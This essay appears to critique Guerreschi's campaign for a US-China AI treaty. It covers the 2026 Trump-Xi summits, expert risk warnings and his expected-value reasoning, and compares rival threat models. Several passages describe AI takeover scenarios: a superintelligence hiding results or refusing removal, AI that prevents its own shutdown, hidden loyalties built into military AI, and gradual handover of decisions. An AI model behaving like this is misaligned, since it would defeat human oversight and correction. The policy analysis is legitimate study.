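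Guerreschi keeps part of the federal idea in his tests for a "proper" treaty, which must prevent superintelligence, prevent grave misuse, and reduce the concentration of power and wealth. A US-China deal could pass the first two tests and still fail the third, because the two governments might police everyone else and exempt themselves. Even a fair ban would only stop power from becoming more concentrated. To make power less concentrated, the treaty would also have to share out money, technology or votes, which the constituent assembly was supposed to arrange. Guerreschi still says he has a better treaty-making method than the diplomats of 1946 had, but he now puts most of his effort elsewhere. The Strategic Memo has 13 pages on enforcement mechanisms and more than 170 pages of psychological profiles.

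### Could the enforcer become a dictatorship?

An organisation that could stop anyone on Earth from building superintelligence would have to find secret projects and overrule the governments hiding them. If a small group took control of it, they could use those powers against anyone. Guerreschi takes this objection seriously. The topics of Lifeboat Foundation's long interview with him, *Why a global federation might be needed to manage AI*, include "Dictatorship concerns are very reasonable" and "Genuine risk of global dictatorship".

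In his April 2024 design, Guerreschi hoped that the new organisation would become a "democratic and resilient singleton". A singleton is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. The organisation might also have exclusive control of one or a few of the world's most capable AI systems, so anyone who captured it would control those systems too.

Guerreschi replies that such power already exists. He and Savio call the present order a "global anarchical oligarchy", in which five states can block any binding UN resolution and those with the most guns and money rule the rest. In the keynote he compared China's surveillance of its own people with American surveillance of foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. He is right that the alternative to his treaty is not a world of free and equal nations, but today's power is divided among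 rivals, and that division protects people. Edward Snowden could escape American prosecutors by staying in Russia, and a Chinese dissident can move to America. A world authority would leave such people fewer places to go. To reduce the danger, it would have to replace some of the power security agencies already have, and the agencies would probably resist.

His second defence is the design of the organisation. It would hold only powers that states, communities and individuals could not reliably exercise themselves. Checks and balances would restrain it, as would regular constitutional conventions. Guerreschi and Savio add citizens' assemblies and rules for revising the charter by supermajority. The interview also covers targeted surveillance as an alternative to mass surveillance, and a warrant process that involves ordinary citizens, similar to the citizen gatekeepers of his "CivicRoom".

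Targeted oversight is realistic as long as the most advanced AI needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But Guerreschi expects dangerous AI to spread far more easily than nuclear weapons did. If a few racks of chips in a warehouse were one day enough, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere, and it would be much harder to keep their powers narrow. The checks and balances in the US constitution, his favourite precedent, also did not prevent the growth of the surveillance apparatus he condemns in Washington. He and Savio admit that concentrated wealth has let a few people distort American politics, but they trust that constitution-writers have learned a lot since 1787.

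### Public opinion and Trump

Guerreschi thinks the politics favour a treaty. In the early 2026 appeal he wrote that 63% of US voters think it likely that humans will lose control of AI, 53% think it at least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity, and 77% support a strong international treaty. He doesn't say who did the polling, when, or how. He also words the 77% figure carelessly, since he first seems to mean 77% of the worried 63%, which would be just under half of all voters, but later says he means all voters.

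If these numbers are accurate, a president could probably propose a treaty without defying the public. They don't show that voters would accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, or that they care enough to change their vote. The public debate in 1946 centred on what Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a widespread but mistaken belief that there was a single "atomic secret" America could keep from the Soviets. Scientists tried to correct this belief, with little success, and opponents of international control made use of it.

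The LessWrong readers who responded to the appeal were more interested in Trump than in the polls. One told Guerreschi's team to use its influence to help remove Trump from office instead. Guerreschi replied that this was very unlikely to happen, and that Vice President JD Vance, who would take over, would be an even better target for the campaign. The reader thought a good AI policy from Trump was even less likely, because AI companies had far more money to influence him with and a politician who had kept rejecting treaties would probably reject the next one. Guerreschi answered that money was not Trump's only motive, that appealing to his vanity might also work, and that low approval ratings would make him more open to a good plan from people he trusted.

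Guerreschi's argument doesn't depend on Trump having noble motives, and leaders have signed useful treaties for selfish reasons. But needing a success doesn't make a leader choose well, and vanity affects a treaty's terms as well as the decision to negotiate. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and Zaidi and Dafoe count that pride among the reasons the plan became more hawkish.

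### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Guerreschi had placed his hopes in four meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026, three of which have taken place. Just before the May meeting in Beijing, Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) for narrow talks on testing AI for extreme risks. Singer called a grand bargain to end the AI rivalry "neither realistic nor desirable", and recalled that the first official US-China talks on AI, in 2024, had failed because the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese wanted export controls lifted.

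After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Salvador (2026), in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, saw this as a major step. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but does not mention AI.

In September, US and Chinese officials discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit that followed, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the agreement from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have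 to report.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than their countries' accord of November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) describes. But the new agreement restricts only how armies use AI and doesn't limit how capable companies make it. Bessent also said that American labs needed to stay ahead, and the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week.

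Trump used the Shenzhen gathering to oppose any global regulation that might "control or stifle" AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That supports Guerreschi's view that Trump is the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that Xi would accept a binding treaty if Trump offered one. The Soviet Union also favoured international control in principle, but refused it after seeing what inspection would involve. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a Chinese government that wants protection from American cyber capabilities but also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead. Guerreschi himself said in 2024 that Chinese promises of equal rules for all countries might prove "just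 hegemonic" if no action followed.

None of the three meetings produced a limit on building more powerful AI or any inspections. The fourth is due in Miami in mid-December, and tariffs are the main unresolved issue. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

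## His expert warnings and odds, compared with AI safety researchers' views

Guerreschi relies mainly on statements by prominent people in the field as evidence that AI is dangerous enough to need such a treaty. In September 2025 he told effective altruists that Elon Musk, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and many other AI leaders warn of a high risk of extinction. Musk founded xAI, Amodei runs Anthropic and Altman runs OpenAI, so three of the four have been building the technology they warn about. Hinton is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

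### The warnings he cites

The expert warnings Guerreschi summarizes are real, but some are vaguer than his summary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quote several in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Amodei gave a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That is less specific than "extinction", since it would include disasters that humanity survives, though a 10% risk is still high when everyone's life is at stake. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but he gave no odds and was writing in February 2015, before OpenAI existed.

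Warnings from people who sell AI are somewhat credible, because they invite regulation and could frighten customers. But they can also work as advertising by implying that the product is powerful, and the people who give them have kept building AI. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has suggested that he takes part in the AI race because it would go on without him. This reasoning supports Guerreschi's case for a treaty better than the odds of catastrophe do, because a developer who thinks this way won't stop alone but might accept a rule that also stopped his rivals.

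Surveys are a better guide to expert opinion than the views of a few famous people. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most gave lower odds. The quotations also don't specifically mention a few people capturing AI's power, so they give little support to that half of Guerreschi's warning.

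In his early 2026 appeal, Guerreschi lists five people who he says have independently called for or endorsed the Baruch Plan as a model for AI: Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Jaan Tallinn; Ian Hogarth of the UK's AI Safety Institute; and Nick Bostrom. He says none of them belongs to the coalition. But even in his own account, "endorsed" is too strong for some of them. He quotes Bengio calling the plan "an important avenue to explore", which recommends studying it. Clark and Tallinn suggested it. Hogarth and Bostrom only "referenced" it, which doesn't show that they want to repeat a plan that failed.

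Guerreschi argues that the Baruch Plan analogy deserves to be taken seriously because so many people at the frontier of AI use it. That is true, but the plan is the best-known attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control, so anyone who thought about controlling AI would probably come across it, whether or not it was a good model.

Hinton and Bengio have given clearer support to one of his aims by signing the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Steve Bannon, one of the people Guerreschi hopes will persuade Trump, also signed it. But signing the call doesn't commit anyone to a federal world body.

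### The twelve-month forecast

In September 2025 Guerreschi also wrote that there were "perhaps 12 months before the race becomes unstoppable". He said that Musk and Amodei expected superintelligence by 2026 and that the window for action would close after 2025. He also said his campaign would shut down unless it raised $60,000 by 25 September.

These deadlines have not held up well. Superintelligence as Guerreschi defines it has not arrived, because AI outdoes the best people at only some kinds of intellectual work, not nearly all. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI reports only one grant from that autumn, for $10,000, and it carried on. By early 2026 Guerreschi was describing a window from 2025 to 2027, in which the critical moment would be Trump's first summit with Xi, then due in April. The summit took place in May, and Briefs.co's *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI Guardrails. Nothing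 Got Signed* (2026) reported that it ended with no formal AI framework or working group. The twelve months ran out in September. The coalition is now trying to fund another 18 months of work, so it evidently doesn't think the race has become unstoppable.

He hedged with "perhaps", and AI advanced very quickly over those twelve months, so his urgency was not misplaced. But nobody can observe the moment when a race becomes unstoppable, so the deadline is easy to move.

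Scher and colleagues give a better reason to hurry. They cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computation needed to train an AI to a given ability by a factor of three each year. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and leave those below 10^22 unsupervised. At that rate, an AI that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 in about four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A treaty would therefore get steadily harder to enforce, rather than becoming impossible to enforce on a particular date. They propose restricting research on better methods partly to slow this decline in the computation needed.

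### His expected-value estimate

Guerreschi also estimated the campaign's chances, giving himself a 5–15% chance of influencing Trump and Trump a 10–30% chance of succeeding if influenced. He put the overall chance at 1–3%, a narrower range than the 0.5–4.5% obtained by multiplying those figures.

His narrower range is reasonable as a central estimate. If every value in his two ranges is equally likely, and the two are independent, the product falls between 1% and 3% about three-quarters of the time. More seriously, he doesn't say where either range comes from. For Trump to "succeed", Xi would have to agree, the two governments would have to settle on binding terms, inspectors would have to catch secret projects, and the treaty would have to avoid entrenching a few rulers. For the overall chance to be 10–30%, each of these four steps needs on average a 56–74% chance if the earlier ones succeed.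 That seems optimistic for talks that have so far produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

He then compared his campaign with what he called traditional approaches, which he estimated cost $10–100 million and have about a 0.1% chance of success. He rated their expected value "near zero" because, he said, no UN treaty has constrained superpowers. That is wrong, since the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023 under a convention that diplomats negotiated at the UN's disarmament conference. He put the cost of his own campaign at $100,000–500,000 and called its expected value "essentially infinite", because it might prevent the extinction of all consciousness that began on Earth.

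Expected value is the chance of success multiplied by the value of succeeding. If success is infinitely valuable, a 0.1% chance of it is worth as much as a 3% chance, because both are infinitely valuable. The traditional approaches would then be worth as much as Guerreschi's campaign, as would anything else with some chance of working, such as a letter to the White House. He wrote that his plan would beat almost any alternative even at a 0.1% success rate, yet he treated the other approaches as nearly worthless at that same rate.

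Guerreschi's argument would be stronger if it assumed a finite payoff. A 2% chance of success would then be worth twenty times as much as a 0.1% chance, and his campaign is also much cheaper. At $500,000, it would match a $10 million effort with a 0.1% chance of success even if its own chance were only one in 20,000. A donor could therefore reject his odds and still think the campaign a reasonable bet. But the 0.1% is also a guess, and if the traditional approaches had a 2% chance, his campaign would need a one in 1,000 chance to match them.

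The donor would also have to allow for harm, since Guerreschi accepts that a badly designed treaty could turn into a dictatorship. If his campaign were half as likely to produce such a treaty as a good one, and the bad treaty did as much harm as the good one did good, the expected benefit would fall by half.

### Five other ways of framing the danger

Scher and colleagues, like several other writers on AI safety, share many of Guerreschi's fears. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep the Future Human, that no human group can win the race. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar is more worried about AI that obeys its owners. She wrote it for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

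*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, starts from national security and relies on deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *AI 2040* (2026), by Larsen and colleagues, also relies on deterrence but combines it with an international deal.

| Source | Main danger | How it would come about | Remedy |
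|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Human extinction | Developers build a superintelligence whose goals they can't set or check | A halt led by the US and China, with limits on chips, training and research |
| Keep the Future Human | AI replaces every human group in charge | Competitors hand over more and more decisions, and AGI improves itself | Caps on computing power, strict liability and licensing |
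| Hadshar | A handful of people rule through obedient AI | Coups by AI workforces, extreme wealth and manipulated information | Audits, AI that follows the law, transparency and wider access |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One state dominates the rest or loses control of its AI | A state makes a bid for AI supremacy | Threats of sabotage, chip controls and stronger domestic industry |
| Larsen and colleagues | Extinction or irreversible concentration of power | Developers race to superintelligence | A deal to slow development, with many companies deterring one another |

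### Rival dangers or one problem?

Guerreschi gives loss of control and capture equal weight and wants one treaty to prevent both. Scher and colleagues consider loss of control the greater danger, because they think humanity could probably survive an extreme concentration of power but not a misaligned superintelligence. They admit that their proposed agreement creates some authoritarian risk, because governments would centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers. They accept this risk and argue, in almost complete agreement with Guerreschi, that the race is worse in this respect too, since an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control.

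The disagreement would matter if Trump and Xi offered a treaty that reliably stopped superintelligence but left both governments more powerful. Scher and colleagues would have good reason to accept it, but Guerreschi would have to reject it under his own tests for a "proper" treaty, even though he ranks extinction as the worst outcome.

Aguirre doubts that anyone could capture a superintelligence. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to obey the fern, the fern would be too slow and limited to give meaningful orders. In his view, the US government and the Chinese Communist Party would both lose control of their countries. If he is right, one of Guerreschi's two outcomes, that someone captures the superintelligence, becomes impossible once it arrives, and leaders like Trump and Xi have a selfish reason to stop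 the race.

The analogy illustrates the difference in speed vividly but proves less than Aguirre suggests. Shareholders control companies they barely understand by watching a few results and replacing the managers. This works only while the managers can't hide the results or refuse to leave, so the argument depends on whether a superintelligence could do both. Aguirre says only that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", and he has some hope for very different designs.

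Hadshar supplies much of what Guerreschi's account of capture lacks. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. With AI workers, a small group would not need so many people or their consent. Hadshar describes several ways such a group might take over even a mature democracy, none of which requires anyone to control a runaway superintelligence. Military AI might obey a head of state instead of the law. A company might build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later bought. Or AI companies might come to pay most of a government's taxes, so that the government no longer depended on its citizens' work.

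She is also more careful than he is about what would happen after a takeover. Seizing one government would not give someone control over all the world's important decisions, because no single institution has that control today. Competition might spread capable AI widely, and people who already have power would fight to keep it. Guerreschi goes from control of a superintelligence to lasting rule without discussing these obstacles.

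*Superintelligence Strategy* presents the dilemma closest to Guerreschi's. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, while one that keeps control threatens its rivals' survival. But they treat the concentration of power as a threat to other states. The deterrence they propose might stop one country from dominating the world while leaving each country's rulers free to use AI against their own people.

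Some remedies may reduce one danger while increasing the other, and some would reduce both. Hadshar points out that a single developer with no rivals would have less reason to neglect safety, so a monopoly might reduce the risk of an AI takeover while giving enormous power to whoever ran it. Guerreschi's proposed public lab would face this trade-off. A halt would reduce both dangers, and so would audits for hidden goals in AI systems, whether people planted them or they arose in training.

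### Degrees of lost control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divide loss of control into three degrees in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, whereas Guerreschi's fork makes it sound like a single event. They rated twelve scenarios from other people's work by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

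Experts disagree about how much the term "loss of control" should cover. Stix and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes reversible losses of control, whereas the International AI Safety Report includes only those with no clear way to regain control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose members believe that nobody could ever regain control of a superintelligence activated before alignment was solved. This view is close to Guerreschi's bad cases. His good case, in which a benevolent AI permanently prevents anyone from turning it off, doesn't fit any of the three degrees of loss of control, because it is permanent but not harmful. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain.

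The lesser degrees of loss of control matter for his strategy because a bounded disaster could come first and frighten governments into a treaty, much as Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan. Stix and colleagues also recommend measures that need no treaty, such as giving an AI system only the access and permissions its task requires. These could prevent smaller disasters even if Trump and Xi never signed anything, so the coalition is wrong to say that no other safety work matters without a US-China deal. But Stix and colleagues support Guerreschi's view that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because they think even aligned systems might sometimes malfunction.

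Aguirre describes a gradual loss of control that Guerreschi mostly overlooks. A chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers has to use them too. The advice is good "over and over again", until the executive only clicks to approve it. Nobody seizes control, and there may never be a moment when it is clearly lost. A treaty that banned only superintelligence would not prevent this.

### Enforcement and the need for a federal body

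Scher and colleagues go into far more detail about enforcement than Guerreschi does in his essays and appeals. Besides the ban above 10^24 operations, they would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

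Aguirre would start with a cap of 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher, though he counts the computation behind a model's output as well as its training. Keep the Future Human also describes chips that need regular permission to keep working, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding that permission. The gap between the two caps shows how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. Guerreschi's idea of the most capable AI that humans can still control raises the same question of where to set the limit, and he doesn't offer a number.

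Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that bid for dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage its project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They think the superpowers are already close to this situation. Aguirre warns that much the same behaviour might start a catastrophic war, because the attacks would stop only once all sides had lost the ability to race or to attack. Scher and colleagues would also allow states to disrupt a forbidden project, but only after diplomacy and sanctions, and under an agreement that told everyone in advance what was forbidden. This advance notice makes a misunderstanding less likely, which is a good argument for Guerreschi's preference for a treaty over deterrence alone.

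He also agrees with Scher and colleagues that the United States and China have to lead, and that a halt in one country would achieve little. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Guerreschi is trying to create it, so his campaign and their draft could complement each other.

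When he announced the coalition, Guerreschi called for a "global federal intergovernmental organization". None of the five views compared with his goes that far. Aguirre comes closest, proposing an international agency that would agree limits on computing power with its member states. According to *Keep the Future Human*, those limits would then have legal force in each state. This is federal in a narrow sense, but it includes no constituent assembly or redistribution of wealth. Hendrycks and colleagues leave enforcement to rival states. In *AI 2040*, many companies deter one another, which might also make it harder for a global authority to gain a monopoly on advanced AI. Hadshar prefers to spread power through measures such as building data centres in democracies outside the United States, and warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize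 power.

Scher and colleagues would give the decisions to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. They argue that a small council can adapt quickly and reflects who has power over AI. This is a more practical way to stop superintelligence soon than Guerreschi's federation. But until other states joined, the two governments could agree to lift the ban for themselves, with no other council member to object.
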